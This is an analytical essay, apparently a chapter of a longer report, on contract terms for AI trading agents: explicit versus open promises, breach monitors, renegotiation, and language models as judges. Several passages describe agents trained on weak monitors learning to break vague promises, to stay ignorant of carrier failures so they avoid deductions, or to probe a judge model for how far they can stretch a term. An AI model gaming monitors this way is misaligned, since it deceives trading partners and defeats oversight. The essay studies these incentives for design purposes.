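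Researchers could separate honest hedging from evasion by independently varying how reliable carriers are and how common higher bidders are, as in the experiment proposed earlier for people. If the penalty made promises vaguer only when carriers were unreliable, the agents would mostly be protecting themselves from bad luck. If the penalty made promises vaguer when carriers never failed but higher bidders were common, and the agents then sold the stock to those bidders, this would be the first direct evidence for the training argument.

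## Requiring explicit terms and the flexibility it costs

If penalties for breach push agents towards vague promises, the most direct remedy is to refuse such promises. A marketplace could require every agent to state who will do what, how much and by when, and reject offers that omit any of these. Unlike a deduction for vague wording, this doesn't need a monitor that can recognize vagueness. If a form has a box for the deadline, a program can reject "promptly" because it is not a date.

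### What explicit terms would change

In the worked example on training, only a penalty above 20 stopped the agent from cheating. Suppose the agent may make only clear promises. Keeping one earns 10 points, and breaking one earns 14 points minus 90% of the penalty. The agent then does better by keeping its promise if the penalty is above about 4.4.

A smaller penalty also hurts honest agents less. Under a penalty of 20, an agent whose carrier fails 30% of the time did best with a vague promise, which earned it 7.4 points. With clear promises and a penalty of 5, it would earn about 8.7, as long as buyers trusted its promises as much as before.

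Explicit terms protect buyers who would read too much into a vague promise, as many people did in the experiments on persuasion. Suppliers benefit too, because they know before shipping what will count as a breach. The developer also gets more informative reports, because the monitor misses far fewer broken promises.

### The delivery promise as a record

The supplying agent's promise could take this form:

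| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Party | The supplying agent, to the purchasing agent |
| Action | Deliver parts to the buyer's warehouse |
| Quantity | 500 units |
| Deadline | Friday, 17:00, by the warehouse clock |
| Exception | If the carrier cancels its Friday run and the supplier warns the buyer by 09:00 that day, the deadline becomes Tuesday, 17:00 |
| Evidence | Warehouse log for arrivals, carrier's notice for a cancellation, message record for the warning |

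When the supplier submits this record, a program checks that the quantity is a number, the deadline is a date and time, and every condition has a source of evidence. It returns an incomplete record before the buyer can rely on it. At 17:00 on Friday, the monitor adds up the units in the warehouse log. If there are fewer than 500, it looks for the carrier's notice and the supplier's warning. If it finds both, it counts the units again on Tuesday. Otherwise, it reports a breach.

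| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 500 units arrived on Friday at 16:00 | Kept |
| 500 units arrived on Monday, and the carrier had run normally on Friday | Breach |
| 500 units arrived on Monday, after a cancellation and a warning at 08:30 on Friday | Kept |
| 500 units arrived on Monday, after a cancellation but no warning | Breach |
| 300 units arrived on Friday and no more came, though the carrier ran normally | Breach, 200 units short |

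The simpler promise of "500 units by 17:00 on Friday" would have made the third case a breach. The exception spares a supplier that had bad luck and said so in time. But it works only if the evidence comes from someone other than the supplier, which could otherwise claim a cancellation whenever a higher bidder appeared.

Some cases will still be unclear. Suppose the carrier sends one truck with 300 units and cancels a second truck with the rest. The record doesn't show whether this counts as cancelling "its Friday run", so the parties would have to anticipate such cases or let someone else decide. AI agents may not anticipate much without help, as Sajja and colleagues' catering contracts showed. A compulsory field for exceptions would at least prompt them to consider the question.

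### Structured negotiation between AI agents

Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agents were already making agreements of this kind in 2022, each specifying exact sets of permitted moves. But Diplomacy has a fixed list of legal moves, while the designer of a trading form has to decide which actions agents will need to describe.

Agents increasingly have common channels for exchanging such records. More than 150 organizations have adopted Agent2Agent, a standard Google introduced for messages and tasks between agents. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that the standard governs how messages travel but does nothing to make the resulting deals efficient or fair. They propose adding rules for the messages' content. Each message would be an offer, counter-offer, acceptance, rejection or disclosure, and a program would check it against the rules before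 passing it on.

They compared this approach with ordinary conversation, using two language models and 30 negotiations in each condition. Both models always reached a deal when they followed a structured protocol. In free conversation, one model failed once in 30 negotiations (about 97% success) and the other failed twice (93.3%). Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Checking the messages also made the outcomes vary less.

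The first of those success rates looked lower until Albayaydh and Zhao audited the results, because the program reading the conversations had missed some agreements. A breach monitor that made the same error would have no commitment to compare with the agents' conduct, so it couldn't report a breach. Structured offers and acceptances avoid this problem.

Agents may not use a structured format as its designer intended. In an auction whose rules made honest bidding the best strategy, one model bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 trials, and the other in only one. Similarly, an agent can enter an exact date it doesn't intend to meet. Albayaydh and Zhao measured whether agents reached good deals, so their results don't show whether agents are more likely to keep structured promises.

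### Rigid and flexible contracts

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, measured what people gain and lose by fixing a price in advance. In the main version of their experiment, 136 students in Zurich traded for 15 rounds, half as buyers and half as sellers, with new partners each round. The buyer first chose between a rigid contract with a single price and a flexible contract with a range of prices. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, where the price started at 35 points and rose until one accepted. The accepted price became the price in a rigid contract and the minimum in a flexible one, which had a maximum of 140.

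Both sides then learned the seller's cost, which was 20 points with 80% probability and 80 points otherwise. Rigid prices never covered the higher cost, so in those rounds the deal fell through and each side got 10 points. A buyer with a flexible contract could prevent this by paying at least 95.

Finally, the seller chose the product's quality. Normal quality was worth 140 points to the buyer and low quality 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller interested only in money would never choose it. With such sellers, buyers would average 93 points under flexible contracts and 86 under rigid ones, so they should always choose flexible contracts.

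The results were different:

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Low quality when costs were low | 6% | 25% |
| Low quality when costs were high | No trade | 30% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Economists call this grudging performance "shading". The seller stays within the contract but cooperates less than fully. Oliver Hart and John Moore had predicted it in 2008, arguing that people judge an outcome against what their contract permits. A seller with a fixed price gets what was agreed, but a seller with a price range may hope for more than the minimum, feel cheated if it doesn't come, and pay 5 points to cost the buyer 40. When costs were low and buyers with flexible contracts paid close to the minimum, they got low quality more than 40% of the time. They had to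 pay about 75 to get quality as reliable as under a rigid contract.

Buyers therefore did better with rigid contracts, even though these prevented every trade when costs were high. But the two sides' combined profits were about 96 points under either contract, as the value of the trades lost under rigid contracts roughly equalled the damage those contracts prevented. Rigid contracts mostly moved money from sellers to buyers. Buyers chose them exactly half the time, and about half of buyers said afterwards that they had wanted to avoid the risk of ending up with only 10 points.

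This supports explicit terms less than it may seem to. The flexible contract was not vague, since a program could easily check whether a price lay between 40 and 140, and it gave the buyer a clearly stated choice, as Bernheim and Whinston's open terms do. The sellers also shaded out of resentment, and an AI agent trained only to raise its own score would have no reason to give up 5 points to hurt a buyer. If agents never shade, the flexible contract should do better, by 93 points to 86. Agents that imitate human behaviour might shade anyway, but an experiment with students can't show whether they would.

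A narrower price range reduced the resentment. Fehr and colleagues lowered the maximum price from 140 to 95, which was just high enough to allow trade when costs were high. The rate of low quality fell from 30% to 5% in high-cost rounds and from 25% to 19% in the others. Buyers then averaged about 77 points with flexible contracts, only 2 or 3 fewer than with rigid ones. This version had only two sessions, but it suggests that parties who need room to adjust a term should allow no more than they need.

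Shading also depended on how prices were set. In another version of the experiment, the computer drew the prices at random from the earlier auction results instead of letting sellers compete. Shading under rigid contracts rose from 6% to 16%, although the prices were no lower. Fehr and colleagues conclude that competition had made low prices seem legitimate.

Erlei and Reinhold (2012), in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, repeated the main experiment with students in Clausthal and found much more shading. When costs were low, sellers delivered low quality in 32% of rigid contracts and 33% of flexible ones, so rigid contracts had almost no advantage. In a second version, where buyers did not choose the contract type, shading fell to 15% under rigid contracts and 22% under flexible ones. Erlei and Reinhold think that sellers in the first version were punishing buyers for choosing a contract that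 left sellers with less.

Their study had only 80 participants, mostly business or industrial engineering students. Unlike the Zurich students, the buyers were not told which type of contract had been more profitable. But if the study's explanation is right, people may resent explicit terms less when a marketplace requires everyone to use them than when one party insists on them.

### When the specific plan is a bad one

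Unlike suppliers and buyers, whose interests are partly opposed, the two people in Yu and Thompson's study mainly needed to coordinate, so the disadvantage of a specific plan came from its poor fit. Participants saw a grid containing two players and two items to collect, and their bonus depended on how few steps they took. They could send their partner either a specific plan, in which the sender took whichever item was closer and the partner took the other, or a vague plan, in which each player took an item "that's reasonably close".

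The specific plan works badly if the sender's nearest item is also the only one near the partner, because the sender saves a few steps but the partner has to cross the grid. In a first experiment with 40 people, participants usually switched to the vague plan in such cases. They had reason to expect that a partner would understand it, because other participants usually took the vague plan to mean the better division when one was clearly better.

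A second experiment, with 199 people, is closer to setting a rule for a whole marketplace. Participants chose plans for ten grids, then recommended a single plan to a future player who would face the same ten. Those who had seen eight grids that suited the specific plan strongly preferred to recommend it. The more grids participants saw where the specific plan worked badly, the more often they recommended the vague one.

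Participants could not write a better specific plan, such as "you choose first" or one that depended on the grid. A supplier, by contrast, can write an exception for a cancelled carrier and get some of the same flexibility without making the terms vague. The result therefore applies best to circumstances that nobody foresaw or that would take too long to list.

### A break-even calculation

The choice depends on how often explicit terms fit the circumstances and how often agents exploit open ones. Suppose an explicit term fits 80% of the time, and a misfit costs the two parties *c* points between them. An open term always fits, but with probability *s* one party exploits it, at a cost of 4 points. The average cost is then 0.2*c* for the explicit term and 4*s* for the open one. The explicit term is cheaper when

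4*s* > 0.2*c*, or *s* > 0.05*c*.

If a misfit means losing 10 points, explicit terms are worthwhile only if agents would exploit open terms more than 50% of the time. If the parties can easily renegotiate a term that no longer fits, the loss *c* might fall to 3, and explicit terms would be worthwhile once the rate of exploitation *s* passed 15%. Drafting well-chosen exceptions also helps, because it makes misfits rarer. The table shows how often agents must exploit open terms before explicit ones become the better choice.

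| How often the explicit term fits | A misfit costs 10 | A misfit costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 12.5% | About 4% |

These figures are invented, but they show why people with different experiences reach different conclusions. A firm that deals with old partners may see exploitation in one deal in fifty, and explicit terms would leave it worse off in every case in the table. If training has taught agents to break every vague promise, *s* is 100%. With a fit of 80%, explicit terms then do better unless the loss from a misfit exceeds 20.

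Fehr and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation with measured payoffs. Buyers earned 17.9 points more with a rigid contract than with a flexible one when the seller's costs were low, and 19.7 points less when they were high. If behaviour did not change with the frequency of high costs, buyers would earn the same on average from either contract when costs were high about 48% of the time. In the experiment, costs were high about 20% of the time.

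### Renegotiation

In a 2015 follow-up, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder let buyers replace the contract after learning the seller's cost. The seller could not refuse the change, but the new price had to cover the cost. The study had 692 participants, including those in new sessions of the original version.

When costs were high, buyers with rigid contracts revised 80% of them, which saved most of the trades that would otherwise have been lost. When costs were low, they revised only 9%, and more than half of those revisions raised the price for the seller's benefit. Sellers seemed content with a fixed price even though they knew the buyer could increase it, and they shaded in 6% of cases, the same rate as before.

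| | Buyer's profit, no revision | Buyer's profit, revision allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid contract | 78.8 | 85.4 |
| Flexible contract | 72.1 | 80.8 |

Sellers with rigid contracts earned about 18 points either way, so buyers did not gain at their expense. Buyers did better by fixing a price and changing it when necessary than by setting a range from the start. Fehr and colleagues suggest that a range raises the seller's hopes in every round, while a revision raises them only when something has gone wrong. For the delivery promise, it would probably be better to name Friday and renegotiate if the carrier fails than to promise "Friday to Tuesday".

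Revision did harm when buyers used it to push the price below the agreed price. When costs were low, buyers did this in only 4% of rigid contracts and 6% of flexible ones, but sellers then responded with low quality more than half the time. The auction had already brought prices close to the minimum, so buyers had little to gain from a further cut. A supplier with a much higher offer from another customer would be more tempted to revise the price.

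In practice, renegotiation usually needs both sides' consent, and the side that doesn't need the change can demand payment for agreeing to it. Fehr and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartling and Schmidt in which buyers could ask for a better delivery time and sellers could demand more money in return. Sellers demanded much less when the two had begun with a contract than when the experimenters imposed the same starting position. An explicit first agreement may therefore make later changes cheaper, as well as give the monitor something to check.

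Talking can also make flexible terms work better. In another version, buyers with flexible contracts could make non-binding announcements of what they planned to pay at each level of cost. Shading when costs were low fell from 23% to 12%, though buyers still did no better with flexible contracts than with rigid ones. Fehr and colleagues also report that when Brandts, Charness and Ellman let buyers and sellers talk freely throughout the trade, in a setting without competing sellers, flexible contracts clearly did better. AI agents can exchange messages easily, so the result with free communication may be more relevant to them.

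If renegotiation is easy, a dishonest supplier can avoid its obligations without making a vague promise. It can promise delivery on Friday, sell the parts to someone else on Thursday, then blame the carrier and ask to deliver on Monday. A buyer with no other source of parts will probably agree, and the monitor will record an agreed change rather than a breach. Requiring the carrier's delay notice with the request would expose this excuse, but not excuses that leave no independent record.

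### Who can release an agent from its promise

If a buyer finds it doesn't need the parts until the following Wednesday, it can release the supplier from the Friday deadline without asking for anything in return. Only the party relying on the promise must hold this power, because a supplier that could release itself would not be bound.

When an AI agent negotiates for a company, someone must also decide whether the agent can grant a release or only its owner can. If the owner must approve each release, a supplier with a broken-down truck may wait until Monday for an answer the agent could give in seconds. If the agent decides alone, it may give away too much. Albayaydh and Zhao note that training on human feedback tends to make models agreeable, which can lead a negotiating agent to concede too early. A supplier could exploit this by asking for a release in every deal.

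One compromise is to set limits in advance. The owner might let the purchasing agent extend a deadline by one working day, up to twice a month for each supplier, and require it to ask before agreeing to anything more. The limits should stay private, or suppliers will treat the extra day as part of the deadline.

The monitor needs a record of who gave the release, under what authority, when, and for which promise. Without it, the monitor would report a breach that the buyer had already excused. The time matters because a release given before the deadline lets the supplier plan a later delivery, while one given afterward forgives a delivery that is already late. A marketplace that erased these later releases from a supplier's history would mislead the supplier's next customer. The marketplace should also count releases, since a supplier that needs one in every third deal is unreliable even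 if it never commits a breach.

### Lost deals and literal compliance

Renegotiation can't help parties who never reach an agreement. The negotiators in Northern Ireland would probably have lost Sinn Féin's support if they had insisted on a fixed date for the IRA to disarm. Two companies may likewise agree to develop a product together without agreeing on who will own later improvements. A marketplace that required them to settle ownership before signing would lose the deal.

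Losing even a few deals raises the break-even rate of exploitation considerably. Suppose each deal is worth 20 points before any misfit or exploitation, and one in ten fails to close because the parties must be explicit. With a fit of 80% and a misfit cost of 3, agents would have to exploit open terms about 64% of the time before explicit terms were worthwhile, compared with 15% if no deals were lost. With a misfit cost of 10, they would have to do so 95% of the time.

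AI agents have seldom lost deals this way in simple trades. Sajja and colleagues' models nearly always agreed on explicit terms, and Albayaydh and Zhao's did so every time they bargained under a structured protocol. But these agents were settling prices and quantities, not a dispute that one side could not concede. When Albayaydh and Zhao tested fair division among three parties, only 4.2% of attempts succeeded, and they treat the task as a failed experiment.

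An agent can also meet every stated term and still defeat the purpose of the deal. The supplier may deliver 500 units at 16:55 on Friday in crates that the warehouse can't open without damaging the parts, and the promise would be logged as kept. The buyer can require standard crates next time, but the supplier can then save money on something else that the terms don't cover. Each new field closes one gap, but it also makes the record longer and adds another term that may not fit the circumstances.

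Explicit terms can also be weak. To avoid penalties, a supplier might promise delivery "by the end of next month" when it expects to deliver on Friday. The deadline is precise, but the set *R* of permitted actions includes weeks of delay. Such a deadline does less harm than "promptly", because the buyer can see exactly how little the supplier has promised and compare it with other offers.

Agents may also neglect whatever the record leaves out, as in Wang and Huang's model of evaluation. A supplier that risks a penalty for lateness but not for careless packing will hurry the packing. Even the rigid contracts in Zurich specified only the price, and the buyers depended on the sellers' goodwill for quality. Adding a field for careful packing to the record would not help much if nobody could check the packing.

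Bernheim and Whinston's argument is a reason to leave the buyer some discretion here, for example over whether to place a second order. A rule requiring explicit terms can allow this if the form accepts an entry such as "the buyer may order again if it chooses". The rule should require agents to state clearly who may decide what, without making them settle every decision at signing. Quantities and dates are easy to state and check, so they suit compulsory fields. Careful packing and prompt help with unexpected problems are harder to state and check, so the parties may still need words such as "reasonable" for these.

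## Keeping terms open and changing how they are judged

In the worked example on training, agents gain by breaking vague promises because the monitor catches only 10% of them. A marketplace could keep allowing vague wording but get better at catching agents that abuse it. If the monitor caught half of all broken vague promises, the penalty needed to stop cheating would fall from 20 to about 4.4. An honest supplier could still write "reasonable efforts to deliver promptly" when it didn't know whether its carrier would run, and nobody would need to list every way a delivery can go wrong. On this view, vague wording does little harm by itself, and suppliers exploit it because they get the benefit of every doubt.

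### Rules for reading unclear terms

Courts in many countries may read an unclear term against the party who drafted it, a rule lawyers call *contra proferentem*. Suppose the supplier wrote "promptly" and delivered on Monday. If the word could reasonably mean either Friday or Monday, a monitor applying this rule reads it as Friday. This gives a supplier that means Monday a reason to write "Monday".

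The rule works best for ambiguous words like "biweekly", which have only a few possible meanings. For "promptly", the monitor must decide how short a delay the buyer could reasonably have expected, and the buyer will always argue for a shorter one. The monitor also needs to know who drafted the term. Two agents that trade proposals for eight turns may both have written it, and a supplier could avoid being the drafter by asking the buyer to suggest the wording.

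The monitor could instead hold the supplier to what the buyer reasonably relied on. Suppose the buyer writes that its production line starts on Saturday morning, and the supplier replies that it will make reasonable efforts to deliver promptly. The supplier has good reason to know that the buyer will expect the parts by Friday, so the monitor should judge whether the supplier made reasonable efforts to deliver by then. If the supplier had warned that the carrier might not run, the buyer could not claim to have relied on a firm date. Buyers could abuse this rule by slipping a deadline into every conversation, so the monitor should count only deadlines that the supplier had a fair chance to notice and dispute.

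A duty of good faith concerns the supplier's motives. In American commercial law, as Scott and Triantis explain, it means honesty and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. The duty would distinguish a supplier whose machine broke down from one that sold the parts to a higher bidder, but only if the monitor could see the supplier's stock and sales records. If the supplier refuses to provide them, the monitor could count the refusal against it, as courts often do in civil cases when a party fails to produce evidence that might clear it.

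Good faith may be a lower standard than "reasonable efforts." Some American courts have treated even "best efforts" as little more than good faith, while others have required reasonable diligence. The parties should therefore say which standard they mean.

The agents could also record what each understands the terms to mean before they agree. A program could privately ask each agent when it expects delivery and what would excuse a delay, then show each the other's answers. If the buyer says Friday and the supplier says Tuesday, they can settle the difference or sign knowing that it exists. If both say Friday, the monitor can use that date to judge "promptly". A supplier that plans to sell elsewhere can still answer "Friday", but the monitor can then compare that definite answer with the supplier's records.

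This procedure would defeat the purpose of constructive ambiguity, because the answers would reopen the dispute that the negotiators meant to set aside.

In training, a developer can also lower an agent's score for being vaguer than its knowledge warrants. The deduction considered earlier, 2 points for every vague promise, pushed honest agents with unreliable carriers into naming dates they would often miss. The developer could instead apply the deduction only when the simulation has told the agent that its carrier is reliable. With a penalty of 10 for breach, an agent with a reliable carrier would then earn 9 points by breaking a vague promise and 10 by keeping a clear one. An honest agent whose carrier fails 30% of the time could still promise vaguely and earn 7.7.

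Dishonest agents with unreliable carriers would still escape the deduction. Others might learn not to check whether the carrier was running, since an agent that doesn't know can't be penalized for being vaguer than its knowledge. The developer should therefore also count as known whatever the agent could easily have found out. After deployment, nobody has a complete record of what the agent knew, as they do in simulation, so the method is mainly useful in training.

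### Paying for drafting or for disputes

Scott and Triantis explain the choice of wording as a trade-off between drafting costs and enforcement costs. Suppose exact terms cost $2 more per deal to work out, but judging an open term costs $30 more than checking an exact one. If both kinds of term work equally well, the open one is cheaper as long as fewer than one deal in fifteen leads to a judgment.

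This helps explain why businesses use vague terms so often. Scott and Triantis report that 17% of the 24,965 contracts in one database contained "best efforts" and 53% contained "reasonable". Low drafting costs with AI agents make explicit wording more attractive, but low-cost automated judges do the same for open wording.

A judge can also use information that the parties didn't have when they signed. When the brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer business, it agreed to pay a royalty on each barrel sold and to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. The seller later sued, and the judge measured Falstaff's efforts against the sales of two similar brewers. A monitor could judge "promptly" the same way, by comparing a supplier with others that used the same carrier that week. If most of them delivered by Saturday, a supplier that delivered on Monday would need to explain the delay.

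An exact measure can stop working after the parties sign. Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for crude oil. After the government began regulating oil prices in the 1970s, the published price no longer followed the market, and the court declined to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have avoided the problem by adding the words "any other appropriate index" to the contract.

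Open terms can also make it harder for a party to meet a measure while neglecting everything else. Baseball teams seldom pay players for each home run, because a player might try to hit one when the team needed something else. They more often pay bonuses for broader honours, such as selection for the All-Star team. A supplier that must pack parts "with reasonable care" doesn't know whether the judge will look at the crates, the padding or the labels, so it has reason to take care over all three. This advantage, like the benefit of costly lawsuits, shrinks if the supplier can run the judging program itself.

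Scott and Triantis argue that even an unreliable judge can improve behaviour. In one of their examples, a premium finish adds $400 to a product's value but costs the seller $200 more to make. A seller that promises this finish but uses an ordinary one owes $400 in damages, but the court may get the facts wrong. If it finds against 75% of sellers that used the ordinary finish and wrongly finds against fewer than 25% of those that used the premium finish, the first group expects to pay $300 and the second less than $100. The difference is more than the extra $200 the premium finish costs, so sellers do better to provide it. Their incentive depends on how much more often the court finds against those who break their promises than against those who keep them.

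### Who must prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle what a term means, the outcome may depend on who has to prove it. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), a contract called for cotton to arrive on a ship named *Peerless*, but two ships of that name were leaving Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer refused the December cotton, and the seller sued and lost. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.* (1960), a buyer accepted a shipment of "chicken", then sued because it had expected young birds suitable for broiling. It lost because it couldn't prove that the word had this narrower meaning. Scott and Triantis quote the legal scholar Allan Farnsworth's explanation that each plaintiff lost because it had to prove its own reading and couldn't. The other side might also have lost if it had been the one to sue.

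Scott and Triantis argue that parties can choose these rules in the contract, and believe courts would enforce reasonable choices. Some companies already do this in agreements to cover their directors' legal costs. The standard agreement at DAOU Systems covers directors who acted in good faith and presumes that they did. Anyone who disputes this must provide "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one of more likely than not. This is a compromise between paying every director and making honest directors prove their good faith.

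Under "reasonable efforts to deliver promptly", the buyer might first have to show that the parts arrived later than is usual in the trade. The supplier would then have to show that it tried to deliver them promptly, because it holds the stock and sales records. If it produced a carrier's cancellation notice and proof that it had shipped all the parts it had, the monitor would presume its efforts were reasonable unless the buyer proved otherwise.

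But asking honest suppliers for proof can discourage them from performing. In another of Scott and Triantis's examples, an agent can perform at a cost of $100 or breach and pay $105 in damages. If it must also spend $10 to prove that it performed, performing costs $110, so breaching is cheaper. If the other party has to prove the breach, it has no reason to sue an agent that performed. Putting the burden of proof on the supplier therefore makes most sense where its records are automatic and cheap to produce.

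### What false findings cost

Suppose suppliers break 50 of 1,000 agreements that use open terms. A strict judge, who demands strong evidence before finding a breach, catches 40% of the broken agreements and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A looser judge catches 80% and wrongly flags 10%.

| | Strict judge | Looser judge |
|---|---|---|
| Broken agreements caught | 20 | 40 |
| Broken agreements missed | 30 | 10 |
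| Kept agreements wrongly flagged | About 10 | 95 |
| Share of findings that are correct | About 68% | About 30% |

The looser judge catches 20 more broken agreements than the strict judge but wrongly flags about 85 more honest suppliers. It is the better choice only if missing a breach is more than about four times as harmful as wrongly flagging an honest supplier. If suppliers broke 500 of the 1,000 agreements, it would catch 200 more breaches and make only 45 more false findings. A marketplace where many suppliers break their agreements may therefore need a looser judge than one where most are honest.

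The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a supplier gains 4 points by breaking a promise. Under the strict judge, breaking it raises the chance of a finding of breach by 39 percentage points, so the penalty must be above about 10.3 points to deter the supplier. Under the looser judge, the chance rises by 70 percentage points, so a penalty of about 5.7 points is enough. But an honest supplier then loses about 0.57 points per deal to false findings, compared with 0.10 under the strict judge and the larger penalty. If suppliers respond to penalties in this way, it is better to demand strong evidence and punish breaches more severely. This holds only if the fine is the main harm from a false finding. If the marketplace also bans the supplier, each mistake does more harm.

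Most false findings will also involve suppliers that tried but delivered late, since a supplier whose parts arrive on Friday is unlikely to face a complaint. Suppose 190 of the 950 kept agreements involve these late suppliers, and all the false findings fall on them. The looser judge then flags half of those 190. A supplier whose carrier has failed faces a 50% chance of a penalty if it does its best and an 80% chance if it doesn't, so trying gives it little protection.

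These are the suppliers that had an honest reason to be vague. They may respond by raising their prices, refusing uncertain deals or promising a date far in the future. Scott and Triantis also describe research showing that people may take excessive precautions to avoid a mistaken finding against them, so a supplier might book a second carrier that it rarely needs. A developer that trained agents on the looser judge's findings could teach honest agents not to make uncertain promises at all.

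### What clauses do besides being enforced

Some vague clauses are unplanned. *Collaborative Intent* (Hwang, 2022) draws on two dozen interviews with people who make deals inside companies, who described having to win support from many departments, each with its own goals, before and during negotiations with the other company. Hwang argues that vague terms may be by-products of this process. For example, a sales department may want to promise delivery by Friday while the warehouse won't commit to anything before Monday, and both may approve "promptly".

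A judge may struggle to infer what a company intended, because its departments may have intended different things. A procedure that records the company's understanding before signing must also specify who can speak for the company. The same difficulty could arise with an AI agent that takes instructions from more than one department.

Clauses can also guide people who never expect to go to court. Hwang gives the example of a tenant who promises to leave an apartment "clean" and cleans it partly to get a good reference from the landlord. Companies planning a merger often sign a brief term sheet that isn't legally binding, yet behave as though it were. If a monitor could fine companies for breaking such loose promises, their departments might stop approving these promises.

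Hwang's interviews show how dealmakers explain their contracts, but they can't show what share of vague clauses arise this way. Even so, a monitor should not treat vague wording alone as evidence of bad faith.

### Language models as judges

Changing how strictly terms are judged is practical for small deals only if judgments are cheap, which makes language models attractive as judges. To test how well models read contracts, Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, withheld one clause from each of three real contracts and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Models, lawyers and members of the public then chose which of four outcomes the missing clause required. Six models were right 88% of the time on average, compared with 59% for lawyers and 55% for members of the public.

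One of the contracts resembles the delivery example. A tea company told its bottle supplier that it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause required the company to pay for bottles made because of its forecasts. Many of the lawyers who got this wrong assumed that only signed purchase orders counted, which Arbel and Hoffman consider a sensible guess. The models did about as well as members of the public on whether the company had to pay. A second question asked about the price. Of the 84 attempts that had correctly said the company must pay, none chose the right price, and 81 chose the same wrong one.

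Arbel and Hoffman then tested the models on 119 recent contracts and found similar overall accuracy. The models were right about 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market practice, but only 60% of the time when it did not. All six models were wrong about the same five contracts. Because models tend to make the same mistakes, a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

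Their answers can also change with the question. In another test, Arbel and Hoffman asked about each dispute twice, once whether the first party should win and once whether the second should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar (not the Choi of Choi and Triantis), has argued that models' legal judgments depend heavily on how people phrase the question. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed Choi's results for one model, GPT-4.1, on 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal questions:

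| Legal question | Share of rewordings that changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Two of the five | At most 1.8% and 3.0% |
| A third | 2–9% |
| The other two | 28–52% and 31–47% |

Arbel and Hoffman point out that all five questions came from hard appeals, and that the people in Choi's study disagreed about as much as the models did, or more. But negotiators who choose vague words to gain an advantage are likely to produce hard disputes too. If rewording a question can reverse the verdict almost half the time, a supplier's penalty may depend on who wrote the prompt.

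Other research also gives reason for caution. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tests whether models give stable answers about the ordinary meaning of insurance terms and whether those answers match people's. It concludes that large-scale training on text is not enough to prepare models for this work. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones but can still give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) points out that accuracy scores may hide changes in a model's answers from one prompt to another. A model that gets 90 of 100 contracts right under each of two prompts could still have changed its answer on 20 of them.

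In the tests of hidden clauses, answers could also be checked against the missing words, because the parties had written them. No such check exists for "promptly" if the parties never agreed on what it meant. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a similar problem with "landscaping", which can mean improving how land looks or only maintaining it. A model that gives one confident answer hides that both readings are legitimate.

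Arbel and Hoffman recommend using a model's reading as evidence that both sides can challenge, not as the verdict. For the delivery dispute, a marketplace could ask several models the same question in many wordings and publish how often the answer changed. If it changed often, a person would decide. Arbel and Hoffman also suggest "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties agree in advance on a model, its version and how to question it. Fixing the version matters because an update between signing and delivery could change how the model interprets "promptly".

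Both agents could then run the model before signing to see how it would interpret the contract. If it counts delivery on Tuesday as prompt but delivery on Wednesday as late, "promptly" in effect means "by Tuesday". That is fair if both agents know it, but if only the supplier has checked, it knows exactly how late it can deliver while the buyer still expects delivery the Friday before.

### Combining exact and open terms

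Open terms do better than explicit ones when the parties can't foresee what good performance will require but a judge can recognize it afterwards. They are also more useful when disputes are rare and the judge can see the relevant records. The break-even calculation in the previous section took the rate of exploitation as fixed, but a good judge lowers that rate, which favours open terms. Exact terms are still better for quantities and dates.

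Most contracts can use both specific and general terms. Scott and Triantis describe loan agreements that list specific defaults, such as failing to insure property, and also let the lender demand early repayment if it believes in good faith that the borrower may not repay. The general term catches problems that the list missed, and a judge can tell from the list what kind of problem the general term covers.

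The delivery contract could divide the work like this:

| Subject | Wording | Who decides, and from what |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and date | 500 units by 17:00 on Friday | A program, from the warehouse log |
| Cancelled carrier | Tuesday at 17:00, if the supplier warns the buyer by 09:00 on Friday | A program, from the carrier's notice and the messages |
| Other delays outside the supplier's control | Reasonable efforts to deliver promptly | A named arbitrator, from the supplier's stock and sales records |
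| Packing | Reasonable care, including but not limited to standard crates | An independent inspector at the warehouse |

If the carrier sends one truck and cancels the other, a case the explicit record could not handle, the arbitrator decides whether the supplier did enough to deliver the remaining parts. But a supplier that sells those parts to someone else can't use "reasonable efforts" to excuse missing the Friday deadline.

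The words "including but not limited to" matter because courts may read a general term narrowly when a list accompanies it. In one case that Scott and Triantis cite, a lease let the landlord end it "for good cause" and gave examples such as unpaid rent and serious damage. The court held that keeping a dog was not good cause, although the lease forbade dogs. Scott and Triantis also argue that courts should not add vague terms to a commercial contract that contains only exact ones. Parties who want a judge to use discretion should therefore say so in the contract. They should also name the judge before they sign, because once a dispute begins, each side will prefer whoever seems more likely to agree with it.
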